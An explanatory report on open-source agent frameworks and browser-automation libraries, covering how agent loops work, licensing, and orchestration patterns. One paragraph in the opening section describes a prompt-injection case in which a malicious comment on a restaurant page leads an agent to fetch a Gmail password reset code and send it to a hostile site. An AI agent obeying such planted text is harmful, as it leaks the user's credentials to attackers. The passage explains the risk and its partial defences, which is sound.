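# Open-source agent frameworks and browser automation tools as alternatives to proprietary agent products

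## What is an open agent framework, and how does it differ from an agent product?

An open agent framework is freely licensed code for building AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing and carrying out actions, such as opening a web page, filling in a form or running a command, and using the results to decide what to do next. Companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity sell ready-made agents and keep the software closed and under their own control. Frameworks give programmers the parts to build their own agents, though a few open projects are now close to being finished agents themselves. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a toolkit of standard components and coordination mechanisms that makes agents simpler to build. It reports that there were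 more than 100 open-source frameworks in October 2025.

When an agent is called "open," usually only some of its parts are open.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday, between 7 and 8 p.m., at a restaurant with a vegetarian menu, without paying a deposit. A language model can't do this alone, because it only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The task also requires a harness, the software that runs around the model, gives it information, executes its actions and stores its memory.

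The harness first sends the model text containing standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available actions, and an observation, which describes what the browser currently shows. The model returns a tool call, a structured request for the harness to execute a named action, in this case opening a restaurant's booking page. The harness opens the page and sends back the result, which shows tables at 6:30 and 8:15. Neither time meets the conditions. With that result added to the record, the model's next tool call may be to try a second restaurant, which has a table at 7:30. The harness fills in the name and party size, but the next page requires a card deposit, so the agent has to back out or ask the user. At a third restaurant, a confirmation page appears, and the model issues a closing call that reports the booking and ends the cycle.

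An agent is little more than a loop. Zunic (2026) diagrams this loop in *browser-use 1.0.8*, the current release notes for the open-source library Browser Use. The model writes a short piece of Python, an interpreter runs it on the Chrome browser, the output goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model calls a finishing function. "The model, a REPL and CDP. That's the whole agent," Zunic writes. (A REPL is an interactive code interpreter, and CDP is the protocol other programs use to control Chrome.) The description of a sister package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, reads "An agent is just a for-loop."

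Getting the loop to stop at the right moment is harder than starting it. Wang and colleagues sorted 8,710 developer discussions by problem, and problems with how tasks terminate made up 25.6%. Browser Use addresses part of this problem by asking the same model after each run whether the result meets the task. That should catch some failures, but it is a weaker check than asking a different model, since a model that mistook 8:15 for a time before eight may well repeat the mistake when it grades the booking.

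The cycle is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *ChatGPT agent*, an OpenAI help article on a product the company has since withdrawn, describes an agent that checks the user's calendar and email to plan a group dinner, finds a malicious comment while researching restaurants, and follows its instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile site. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach, does not prevent such an error but can contain some of the damage.

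### The layers, and which of them are open

The booking involved up to five layers. The model chose the actions, and the harness ran the cycle. The tools provided the available actions, here those of a web browser, though they could also include a calendar or a command line. All of this ran on the user's own machine or a rented one. A hosting service, a company that runs a layer for a fee and can see what passes through it, may also have run the model, the browser or both.

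Each layer can be open or closed independently of the others, and Browser Use is an example. The library is free under the MIT licence, but Zunic says that its default settings call the company's own model through the company's gateway and drive a browser in the company's cloud. Users pay for both through one key. By changing two settings, they can switch to an OpenAI model and a copy of Chrome on their own computer. If they also switch to a model running on that computer, the company hosts nothing. Users can also call Llama 3.3, a model whose trained parameters anyone may download from Meta, on servers belonging to the hosting company Groq.

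| System | Model | Harness | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, default settings | bu-4.0, hosted by the company | Open | Harness on the user's machine, browser in the company's cloud |
| Browser Use, fully local | Downloaded model | Open | User's machine |
| OpenClaw with Claude or GPT | Closed, hosted by its developer | Open | Harness on the user's machine, model in the developer's cloud |
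| ChatGPT Work on the web | Closed, hosted by OpenAI | Closed | OpenAI's cloud |
| Perplexity Comet | Hosted by Perplexity | Closed extensions on an open browser engine | User's machine and Perplexity's servers |

An open framework that calls a closed model is therefore a mixed system, and calling it an "open-source agent" without qualification obscures the fact that the model choosing the actions is closed. Proprietary products can be mixed too. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, is the subject of a proposed class action filed on November 27, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), the plaintiffs describe Comet as the open-source engine Chromium with Perplexity's own extensions added. They allege that those extensions sent the full address of every page to Perplexity even after users had switched off access to their browsing history.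 No court has tested the claim. If it is right, the open engine did not protect these users, because the extensions that sent the addresses were closed.

Open-source tools can also send data off the user's machine. Browser Use sends usage statistics to its makers unless the user turns this off. The statistics include the addresses of pages visited, with any search terms removed. Unlike with a proprietary product, anyone can read the code that sends the data and remove it.

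### Four kinds of tool

A library is code that a programmer calls from their own program. Browser Use, for example, lets that program operate websites. Someone still has to write the program that takes the dinner request, supplies the user's details and decides what to do when a restaurant asks for a deposit.

LangGraph and CrewAI are kits for orchestration, which means deciding which model, tool or agent acts next and what information it receives. With LangGraph, a developer lays out a job as a graph of steps, such as searching, checking the conditions, asking the user and booking. The software saves its state along the way, so the job can resume after a crash or wait overnight for a human reply. With CrewAI, the developer assigns tasks to agents with different roles. One agent might look for restaurants while a second checks each candidate against the conditions.

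Developers of these kits disagree on what to call them. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, distinguishes frameworks, which offer convenient building blocks, from runtimes, which keep long jobs alive, and harnesses, which come with planning tools, file access and ready-written prompts. Its co-founder concedes in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* (Chase, 2025) that "the lines are blurry" and that LangGraph is probably both a runtime and a framework. LangChain's description of the categories and Chase's article both list OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK as frameworks. These two kits are open source, so companies that sell closed agents also publish open parts for building competing ones.

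OpenClaw is another kind of system, a self-hosted agent that users install and run without writing a program. Fortune (2026) describes it as an "always on" agent that runs on the user's own machine, manages email and controls web browsers. People reach it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, so they would send the dinner request as a text message. OpenClaw relies on an external model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

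In a proprietary agent product, the company makes nearly all of these choices. ChatGPT agent, for example, ran in a virtual browser on OpenAI's computers, worked from screenshots, and paused for the user's confirmation before important actions. Plus subscribers got 40 requests a month and Pro subscribers got 400, and OpenAI kept a list of websites the agent could not visit. Users could adjust some settings but could not swap the model, lift the quota or read the code.

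These categories overlap in practice. Wang and colleagues found that combining several frameworks had become the dominant way to build agents, and Browser Use comes with instructions for connecting it to OpenClaw and to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It is therefore useful to compare tools by how much of the finished agent the user still has to build.

The products' names may also be out of date. ChatGPT agent no longer exists, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* directs its former users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that can operate a cloud browser if the user's account has one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) dates its launch to July 9, 2026. A day later, Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI's separate AI browser would close on August 9, less than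 a year after its release. OpenAI's newest agents are "dots", which the company extended to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Comet still exists under its own name, and Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*, covered a new version in October. But what subscribers pay for has changed. A month earlier, Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported that Perplexity had moved AI control of the browser, Comet's central feature, behind separately metered credits.

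Open tools change just as fast. Browser Use released version 1.0.0 on November 10, 2026, and version 1.0.8 twelve days later. Zunic advises developers to pin the exact version they depend on, because new releases can break their programs. Developers can do this only because the old versions remain available, whereas nobody can keep running last year's version of ChatGPT agent.

### What the licences permit

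Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, including selling it. The MIT licence, which covers Browser Use, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenClaw, requires little beyond keeping the copyright notice. A firm may build a commercial agent on any of them, keep its changes private and pay no licence fee.

Source-available software is code that people can read but whose licence restricts some uses. Dify, a popular platform for assembling agents in a visual editor, is a borderline case. The 2025 version of its licence adds conditions to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Without written permission, nobody may use the code to run a service that gives many customers their own workspaces, and anyone who uses Dify's interface must keep its logo and copyright notice. A restaurant group could install Dify, modify it and run its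 booking assistant free of charge, but a company that wanted to rent out Dify workspaces to a hundred restaurant groups would need a commercial agreement. Dify's makers call the licence open source, but it does not meet the usual definition, kept by the Open Source Initiative, which does not allow a licence to exclude a line of business. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone hoping to compete with Dify's own hosted service, though not to most small users.

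A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run it without the developer's service. The parameters do not reveal the training data or training code, so outsiders can adapt the model but usually cannot rebuild it. The licence may also restrict who can use the model. For example, Meta's terms for Llama 3.3 require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. An agent can therefore combine an MIT-licensed harness with an open-weight model and still not be entirely open source.

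### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Harrison Chase published LangChain in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, as a set of components for linking model calls into fixed sequences. In March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, which put the model in a loop instead: the user stated a goal, and the program kept asking the model for the next action. It drew enormous attention and often went round in circles. Fixed sequences had the opposite fault. As Wang and colleagues recount, LangChain's chains coped poorly with loops and with jobs that had to remember their state, and this led its developers to build LangGraph. (Wang and colleagues call LangGraph's structure an acyclic graph, which cannot be right, since the point was to allow cycles.)

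The Browser Use library followed in November 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, a closed agent that worked in its own browser. Four days later, the small team behind Browser Use was advertising a hosted version, which it said its community had been "asking non-stop" for, and telling developers not to wait for OpenAI to offer programmatic access. The open alternative to a proprietary product had become partly a hosted product itself. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), the product's release notes, the company folded Operator into ChatGPT agent that July.

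OpenClaw began in November 2025 as Warelay, a project by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic complained about the resemblance to "Claude", and finally OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported in February that Steinberger was joining OpenAI; a non-profit foundation took over the code and released version 2.0 in August. In September OpenAI introduced dots, which Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes as always-on agents that people can message through Slack or Microsoft Teams, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Their design is close to OpenClaw's, but they run on OpenAI's machines instead of the user's. In November OpenAI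 added a way for dots to make payments, for example to book a hotel. According to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, the user must approve the merchant, the total and the card before a payment goes through. Someone who builds the same service on an open framework has to decide whether to require that approval.

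## How does a browser-automation library let a model operate a website?

An agent's harness uses a browser-automation library to turn a website into something the model can read, and to turn the model's reply into clicks and keystrokes. Until November 2026, the Browser Use library reduced each page to a numbered list of things to click or fill in, and the model picked from a fixed menu of actions. Since version 1.0, the model writes Python code that controls the browser. The older design is easier to understand, other open tools still use versions of it, and parts of it remain in the new one.

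### Connecting to the browser

Programmers used scripts to control browsers long before language models existed, mostly to test websites. In Chrome they do this through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which Chrome's own developer tools also use, as Cloudflare notes. A program connected over CDP can open a page, read its structure, take a screenshot or send a mouse click. Playwright, an open-source library from Microsoft, wraps these low-level commands in simpler ones and works with several browsers.

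The founders of Browser Use built their first version in about five days in 2024, according to TinyFish's *The web wasn't built for this*, and early versions controlled the browser through Playwright. In 2025 the company dropped Playwright and began sending CDP commands itself. Sweeting explains why in *Closer to the Metal*. Playwright's Python version passes each command through a second program, which slowed the thousands of small queries Browser Use was making to find out where elements sat, how transparent they were and what covered them. The second program also kept its own record of the browser's state, which could become inaccurate. If a tab crashed at the wrong moment, that program could wait forever for a reply, and the developers could only kill it and reconnect.

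Sweeting says many such faults appeared in only 1% of cases. But if a fault occurs in 1% of an agent's steps, the agent has about a 40% chance of encountering it during a fifty-step task.

Browser Use still relies on CDP, so the library works with Chrome and its close relatives, such as Edge, and not with every browser.

### Turning a page into a numbered list

A browser holds each page as a DOM (Document Object Model), a tree that contains the visible text and buttons along with layout boxes, styling hooks and much else that a visitor never sees. Models can read HTML, the written form of this tree, but there is usually far too much of it. *Beyond Pixels* (2025), a study of ways to shrink the DOM, found that 42% of the raw snapshots in its sample exceeded 128,000 tokens, the limit of the model it tested. (Tokens are the words and word fragments in which models process text.)

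In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) examined a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" whose HTML ran to more than 100 lines. Vardanyan used the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers, to describe the field to a model in two lines: a heading, and a text box with its label, a reference number and a note that the field was required.

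The 0.x versions of Browser Use filter the page themselves, keeping the elements a visitor could act on, such as links, buttons and form fields. They drop any that are invisible and number the rest. Ordinary text stays in the list without a number, so the model can tell which price or label belongs to which button. The library can also send a screenshot. According to Webfuse's *DOM snapshots vs screenshots as web agent context*, the library first draws coloured boxes with the same numbers onto the page, so button 5 in the screenshot is also button 5 in the list.

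The model refers to an element only by its number, and the library stores a more detailed address for that number. In the design Sweeting describes, the address includes the browser process that holds the element, the frame it belongs to, Chrome's internal identifier for it, its position on the page and some fallback ways of finding it again. When the model returns "click 5", the harness looks up the address and sends a mouse click to the right place.

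Short numbers also make the agent faster. Zunic's *Speed Matters* reports that in late 2025 the company's own models took 29 milliseconds to read 1,000 tokens and 63 milliseconds to write 10. Writing a token therefore took about 215 times as long as reading one, so the company kept most actions between 10 and 15 tokens long.

### A booking form in four turns

Suppose the agent from the earlier example has reached the booking page of a restaurant that may have a table for four on Friday. The form below is invented and the notation simplified, but the steps follow the 0.x design. The harness reduces the form to this list:

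```
[4] text field "Full name"
[5] text field "Phone"
[6] dropdown "Guests" (selected: 2)
[7] button "Choose a date"
[8] button "Reserve" (disabled)
```

The list takes up about 60 tokens. The model replies with a note to itself, a goal and a set of actions:

```
memory:    Need 4 guests, Friday, 7 to 8 p.m., no deposit.
next goal: Fill in the contact details and open the calendar.
actions:   input_text(4, "Maya Lind")
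           input_text(5, "555 0142")
           select_option(6, "4")
           click(7)
```

The harness carries out the four actions in order. The click comes last because it will change the page, and anything the model had planned beyond that point would be a guess. The harness then waits for the page to settle and reads it again. A calendar has opened, and asterisks mark the elements that were not there before:

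```
[7] button "Choose a date"
*[9]  button "Thursday 10 December"
*[10] button "Friday 11 December"
*[11] button "Saturday 12 December"
```

On the second turn the model returns a single action, `click(10)`. The calendar closes and the site loads the free times for that day:

```
*[12] button "6:30 p.m."
*[13] button "7:30 p.m."
*No deposit for parties of fewer than eight
[8] button "Reserve" (disabled)
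```

The 7:30 table fits, and the line about deposits (which has no number because it isn't clickable) shows that the last condition is met, so the model returns `click(13)`. By the fourth turn the Reserve button is active, so the model returns `click(8)`. The next page reads "Table for 4 confirmed, Friday 11 December, 7:30 p.m.", and the model can finish.

This works because the harness reads the page again after each turn. A successful click shows only that the browser received a mouse event. The site may have rejected a phone number, or an advert may have been covering the button. In *Browser Agents Don't Need Better Models. They Need Better Eyes*, Raj shows an agent that reaches a download button and then spends most of two minutes taking screenshots and scrolling, apparently because it can't tell whether anything has happened. Raj's prototype, which reports after each action what has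 appeared, what has disappeared and whether something that blocked the target has gone, finishes a similar job almost at once. The fault is familiar, although these are single demonstrations and not controlled trials.

For one real page, Raj reports about 20,000 tokens for the full DOM, 1,800 for a text summary of the entire page and 1,100 for a screenshot, though the screenshot covered only the part of the page visible in the window. Zunic found that each image also added about 0.8 seconds to the model's response. Busier pages need longer lists, and the snapshots in Vardanyan's tests ran to between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens even after the browser had stripped out the clutter.

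Sending several actions in one reply, as on the first turn above, saves considerable time and tokens on long forms. Vardanyan timed an agent on a form with 28 fields. When the model could group its actions, it needed 10 tool calls, 105 seconds, and 154,000 tokens. With one action per call, it needed 38 calls, 245 seconds, and 260,000 tokens.

### Text, screenshots or both

Some agents work without any list. The model receives a screenshot and returns a position to click, such as 156 pixels from the left edge and 50 from the top. OpenAI's Operator worked this way, and so did an early open-source imitation by Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers and makes the open-source library Stagehand. Browserbase's *Evolving computer use with code* reports that the models had learned to place clicks on screens of particular sizes and sometimes missed buttons completely when someone resized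 the window. They also couldn't act on anything outside the screenshot.

Calendars also cause trouble, because each day may be a square only 24 pixels wide among thirty others that look almost the same. When Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, it spent several minutes on one date. Numbered boxes don't help much, because the labels overlap and make the calendar unreadable. Vardanyan also tried laying a chessboard grid over the page and gave it up for the same reason. These tests are more than a year old and newer models may well click more accurately, but a text list avoids the problem altogether when the site labels its buttons properly, as the invented restaurant did.

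Many sites don't label their controls. Vardanyan found unlabelled calendar and dropdown buttons even in well-known form builders. In a text list, such a calendar appears as a column of buttons with no labels. The model may also try to click something underneath a pop-up window if the list doesn't show that the window is covering the page.

Text control fails on canvas applications. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface as a picture inside a single page element, so the DOM has no cells or shapes to number. Numbered screenshots have the same limit because their labels come from the DOM. Vardanyan extends this limit to screenshots in general, but a model that returns positions can click on a canvas. Vardanyan's own agent falls back on a similar method, using a second model to find the clickable areas in the image.

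Most current tools combine page text with screenshots and give priority to the text. Browser Use worked this way by late 2025, using screenshots only where the model needed them. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry, an outside record, lists DOM text, not images, as what the agent observes. Under the current instructions for agent-browser, a command-line tool, agents should take a screenshot only on request or for content that the DOM can't represent.

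There is little experimental support for this preference. *Beyond Pixels* compared shrunken DOM snapshots with numbered screenshots on the same tasks, and the text version succeeded 73% of the time, against 67% for the screenshots. The sample was small, so the true difference could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in favour of screenshots to 26 in favour of text. The result makes it unlikely that shrinking the DOM reduces accuracy much, but it doesn't show that text is better.

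Some difficulties remain whichever method a developer picks, such as handling embedded forms. Restaurants often embed another company's booking form in a frame, a page within the page, which Chrome may run in a separate process. A library that reads only the main page misses the form's contents, and one that reads the form but loses track of its frame may click in the wrong place. Browser Use therefore began to store the process and frame with every element.

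Pages also change before the model acts. Vardanyan describes a site that replaces a "Cancel" button, numbered 10, with a "Delete" button that gets the same number. An agent using the old list would click "Delete" instead of "Cancel". Vardanyan's harness adds a version to each number and refuses any action that refers to an outdated list. In 2025, Browser Use began subscribing to browser events to detect downloads, crashes and late-loading content between actions. Timing is still hard to get right. Browser Use's documentation for its 0.x versions suggests cutting the waits for page loading and between actions to a tenth of a second for speed, which presumably raises the risk of reading a half-loaded page. In July 2026, the developers were still repairing the check for whether a page is ready, according to NewReleases' *github browser-use/browser-use 0.13.4*.

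Long tasks can exceed the model's context limit. If each page takes 10,000 tokens and the harness keeps all of them, twenty actions fill 200,000 tokens, mostly with out-of-date pages. Browserbase found that its combined text-and-image agent ran into this limit on longer jobs. Vardanyan keeps only the latest page and relies on the model's notes for the rest, crediting the technique to Browser Use. After 15 actions, the full history had passed 43,000 tokens, while the compressed one had levelled off at about 12,600. However, the agent loses whatever the model didn't write down. If the note on the first turn had left out the deposit, a later, harder task might have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

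### When the model writes the code

In 2026 Browser Use abandoned much of this machinery. That April, Zunic argued in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* that every ready-made click or scroll function is a restriction that a programmer imposed before seeing the task. Recent models were trained on large amounts of CDP code, so they can use the protocol without help. The new approach reversed Sweeting's view, from the year before, that agents shouldn't have to know the details of CDP.

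The replacement, Browser Harness, had about 600 lines in four files. One ran the Python that the model wrote, another kept the connection to Chrome open, a third contained small helper functions that the model could edit, and the fourth was a page of instructions. Zunic describes a task in which the model needed to upload a file, but the developers had forgotten to include a function for it, so the model wrote one. When a 12-megabyte file then exceeded the connection's limit of about 10 megabytes, the model read the error message and changed the code to send the file in pieces. A model restricted to a fixed set of actions would probably have failed the task because it had no upload function.

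According to its documentation, Browser Use's older command-line tool printed the clickable elements in response to `browser-use state` and clicked one in response to `browser-use click 5`. Browser Use (2026) replaced it on July 1 with a version that runs the model's Python, and the library made the same change in version 1.0 in November. The interpreter keeps its variables between turns. On the restaurant form, the model could write a short program that fills in the details, opens the calendar, presses the button labelled Friday and prints the free times, which might reduce the four turns to two.

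Numbered elements are still available, but they are now one method among several, and the model can ignore them. Zunic's example of model-written code in version 1.0 includes the command `bu.click(41)`, and an "ultrafast" mode works from the numbers in the accessibility tree.

Browser Use Terminal, a separate program, has a Rust-based agent that is easy to confuse with version 1.0. Users type a browser task into the program, watch the agent work, and can interrupt or redirect it. Python programmers can call the same Rust software through Browser Use's `browser_use.beta.Agent` class. Version 1.0 is instead a Python program built on Browser Harness and Pydantic AI, an open-source agent library, and does not install the Rust software.

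Cloudflare announced in *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (June 2026) that its agents would also write CDP code instead of choosing from a list of actions. Browserbase rebuilt Stagehand around code as well, but models kept failing to write Stagehand code because they had seen too little of it in training. Neither written instructions nor stricter prompts solved the problem, so the company let models write Playwright code, which they knew well, and translated it automatically. Models seem to do best with a browser language they already know, which favours old and popular tools over better-designed new ones.

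All three companies sell browser hosting to agent developers, and Zunic's case rests largely on anecdotes, so this is weaker evidence than three independent experiments. Still, Browserbase and Browser Use are competitors, and both discarded much of their own work.

Vardanyan, who runs a company with its own browser agent, argues for nearly the opposite. If every click passes through one function and carries a label, the harness can block clicks on anything labeled "refund" or "delete" until the user confirms. Code written by the model is more flexible, but it can reach the page by many routes, and a check on one function won't cover them all. Whether the flexibility or the check matters more depends on the job. An agent that handles refunds needs the check far more than one that collects restaurant menus.

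### How much the programmer fixes in advance

In Browser Use, the programmer states a task and the model decides what to do on every page. Other open designs use ordinary code for more of the work.

| Design | What the programmer fixes | What the model decides during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Stagehand v4, as a script | The sequence of steps | Only the steps marked for a model |
| Playwright MCP | The set of available actions | Which action to take, and on what |
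| Browser Use 0.x | The set of actions and the loop around them | Which action to take, and on what |
| Browser Use 1.0 | The task and its limits | The actions and the code that performs them |

Stagehand's current version no longer includes an agent. Its *Migrate Browser Use to v4* tells programmers to write out the steps themselves and call a model only where a page requires judgement. They can do this with `act()`, which performs one action described in words, `extract()`, which reads data from the page, and `observe()`, which proposes an action without performing it. A script for the restaurant could fill in the name and phone number directly and use `act()` only for the calendar. Stagehand recommends having a coding assistant write the script once, so that it can run every week with few or no model calls. Programmers who want a model to control the whole process can instead give it Stagehand's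 functions as tools.

The guide criticises Browser Use for calling a model at every step, even to press a button that never moves. This criticism fits the 0.x versions but is less accurate for 1.0, where one piece of code can cover several steps.

When an error occurs, Stagehand advises retrying only `observe()`, which doesn't change the page. This advice applies to any browser agent, because a failed action such as Stagehand's `act()` may already have clicked, submitted or paid before the error appeared, and retrying it could book a second table.

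Microsoft's Playwright MCP offers Playwright's browser controls to any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. It has no model or agent loop of its own. The agent receives a snapshot of the page's accessibility tree and chooses from a fixed set of actions. This is a convenient way to add a browser to an existing agent, but Vardanyan notes that every snapshot stays in the conversation, so long tasks become expensive unless the harness trims the snapshots.

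Alibaba's Page Agent has the much narrower purpose of controlling a single web application from inside. Its developers adapted the DOM code and prompts from Browser Use, as the MIT licence allows. NewReleases' *github alibaba/page-agent v1.0.0* lists the agent's limitations: it can't move to other pages, use images, hover, drag or work on a canvas. These follow from the choice to work inside one application, and they may not matter much to a company that wants an assistant in its own booking form and can label every button itself.

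### Logins, domain limits and saved runs

Many useful tasks require a login. Browser Use can start a fresh copy of Chrome with no history, keep a separate profile that stays signed in between runs, or work on a copy of the user's own profile. It can also attach to the user's open Chrome window. Browser Use recommends this last option for desktop work because the agent gets the user's existing tabs, cookies and logins once the user approves Chrome's request to allow remote debugging. The agent can then act on every site where the user is signed in, including many unrelated to the task.

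Users can copy their logins to Browser Use's cloud browsers. The company cautions that this copies cookies but not everything else that sites store in a browser, so some sites will ask for the password again.

For passwords, the programmer gives the library a secret and a name for it. The model writes an instruction to type the secret called "password", and the harness enters the real value and replaces it with a placeholder in any text it returns to the model. Zunic points out that this is not a sandbox, since code written by the model can still read the value and a screenshot may show it. Browser Use Terminal can also store the key that an authenticator app uses to generate six-digit codes, which lets an agent complete a two-step login without its owner's help.

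A programmer can restrict the agent to certain sites by listing the domains it may visit. In version 1.0, the helper functions refuse other addresses, and the browser blocks links, redirects and pop-ups that lead to them. The browser does not block them when the agent is attached to the user's open Chrome window. The list also does not cover everything that an allowed page loads from elsewhere, such as images and embedded frames, or all the network requests that the model's own Python might make. Zunic calls the feature "a guard for an aligned model" and recommends a container or virtual machine for tasks that the user doesn't trust.

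People who repeat a task can avoid paying a model to work it out again. In the later 0.x versions, the programmer saves a successful run, and the library identifies the values that could change, such as a name or an email address. It can then repeat the clicks and typing with new values, without calling the model for each step. Browser Use's *Changelog* describes a similar feature of its cloud service, Code Mode, in which the agent writes a reusable Python script instead of only completing the task once.

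A saved run is faster and more predictable than a fresh one as long as the website stays the same. The replay can be set to stop at the first step it can't match, for example if the restaurant has redesigned its calendar. By then it may already have submitted part of the form, so the company advises users to check before they start the agent again. The saved file also needs care because it keeps copies of the pages from the original run, including any personal details on them.

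## How do orchestration kits and self-hosted assistants put an agent together?

A browser library gives an agent actions such as clicking and typing. Most jobs also need a search tool, a second model, a person's approval or something similar, and the software has to decide what to use next and what information to pass to it. With an orchestration kit such as LangGraph or CrewAI, the developer makes those decisions in code or leaves them to a model. Self-hosted assistants such as OpenClaw come with most of those decisions already made.

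### Four ways to decide what happens next

In a LangGraph graph, each node is a step, usually an ordinary function that may call a model, and the edges lead from one step to the next. An edge can depend on a condition, so a failed check can send the job back to an earlier step. All the steps read and update a shared record called the state. If the developer connects a database, LangGraph saves a copy of the state as the job moves from step to step.

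In CrewAI, the developer gives each agent a role, a goal and a short backstory, and writes a list of tasks with the expected output of each. By default, the tasks run in order and each passes its output to the next. In the hierarchical mode, a manager model assigns the tasks and reviews the results. In both modes, an agent chooses its own steps within a task. The roles are only text in a prompt, so a "senior researcher" and an "editor" may well be the same model with different instructions.

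AutoGen, which Microsoft Research published in 2023, has agents post messages to a shared conversation. The agents take turns in a fixed rotation, or a model picks which one goes next. The conversation ends when a participant posts an agreed closing word or when it reaches a limit. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's kit for business software. The successor keeps group conversations and also lets developers fix the order of work with an explicit graph.

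In the OpenAI Agents SDK, agents pass work to each other through handoffs. Besides its ordinary tools, an agent has one tool for each agent it can hand off to. If a customer asks for a refund, the first agent might call `transfer_to_refunds`. The refunds agent then takes over the conversation and receives its full history, unless the developer filters it. To keep the first agent in charge, the developer can instead have it call the second agent as a tool and wait for an answer.

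| Pattern | Who chooses the next step | What the next agent receives | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph (LangGraph) | The developer's code, or a model at marked branches | Fields from the saved state | A case for which nobody wrote a branch |
| Roles and tasks (CrewAI) | The task order, or a manager model | The output of earlier tasks | A poor early result that later tasks build on |
| Conversation (AutoGen) | A rotation, or a model that picks the speaker | The shared transcript | Repetition, or stopping at the wrong time |
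| Handoff (OpenAI Agents SDK) | The agent currently in charge | The conversation so far | The wrong specialist, or two agents passing a request back and forth |

Developers can mix these patterns. A LangGraph node can contain a whole group conversation, and CrewAI has a separate feature, Flows, for setting the order of steps in code.

### One report, produced two ways

Suppose a restaurant owner wants a one-page comparison of three booking services, covering monthly price, contract length and whether each service handles deposits. Every figure needs a source, and the owner wants to read the page before it goes to a business partner. The job and its numbers are invented, but they show how much the pattern matters.

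In LangGraph, the developer might lay the job out like this:

```
fetch pages -> extract facts -> check -> write -> owner approves -> send
     ^                            |
     +------ missing facts -------+   (at most twice)
```

A model extracts the facts and writes the page. Ordinary code does the rest, including checking whether every field has a value and whether the passage the model quotes as its source appears on the website. Suppose each pricing page takes 4,000 tokens, each model call needs 500 tokens of instructions, and each extraction returns 300 tokens of facts. The three extraction calls then use 13,500 input tokens and the writing call uses 1,400, for a total of 14,900.

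In an AutoGen-style group, the developer creates a researcher, a checker and a writer and lets a model choose who speaks. The researcher reads the same three pages, again using 13,500 tokens, and posts the findings. The checker questions a price, the researcher replies, the writer posts a draft, and so on. If each message has *m* tokens and every speaker reads all the earlier messages, a conversation of *n* messages requires reading *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. For eight messages of 500 tokens, that is 14,000. The model that picks the speakers reads the same transcript, which doubles this to 28,000. Including the three pages, the job takes 41,500 tokens, nearly three times the graph's total.

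With sixteen messages, the conversation alone would take 120,000 tokens. The cost would grow less steeply than the token count, because model providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and a fixed rotation removes the calls that pick a speaker. But long conversations between agents are still expensive because the earlier messages are processed again each time an agent takes a turn.

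The two designs also fail differently. Suppose one service doesn't publish its price. The graph goes back twice and then takes whatever route the developer provided. If the developer foresaw the problem, the report reads "price not published"; otherwise, the run fails. In the group, the checker might suggest looking in the service's help pages, though nobody programmed it to. It might also accept an old figure from a review site.

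Every route to the "send" step in the graph passes through the owner's approval. In the group, the owner can be one of the participants, but if a model picks the speakers, it may never pick the owner. A careful developer would not give the group the email tool and would send the report from ordinary code after the conversation has ended and the owner has agreed.

If the computer crashes after the extraction, LangGraph can load the last saved state and continue with the check without repeating the extraction. AutoGen can save a group's state too, but much of that state is conversation, from which the agents have to infer what remains to be done. Even with saved state, if the crash comes just after the email is sent but before LangGraph records that it was sent, the resumed job will send it again unless the email service can detect the duplicate.

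The graph is the better choice for this report because the owner knows the steps in advance. A more open question, such as why bookings fell in March, might justify the group's extra cost.

### What developers struggle with

The broadest evidence on how these kits work in practice comes from a December 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. They collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub that were created or updated between 2022 and July 2025 and had at least a little public attention. They used the projects' topic labels to identify ten widely used frameworks, including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and OpenAI's Swarm, the forerunner of the Agents SDK. They then gathered 11,910 discussions from projects built on the ten and compared the frameworks on ease of learning, development speed, how well they simplify complex functions, performance and ease of maintenance.

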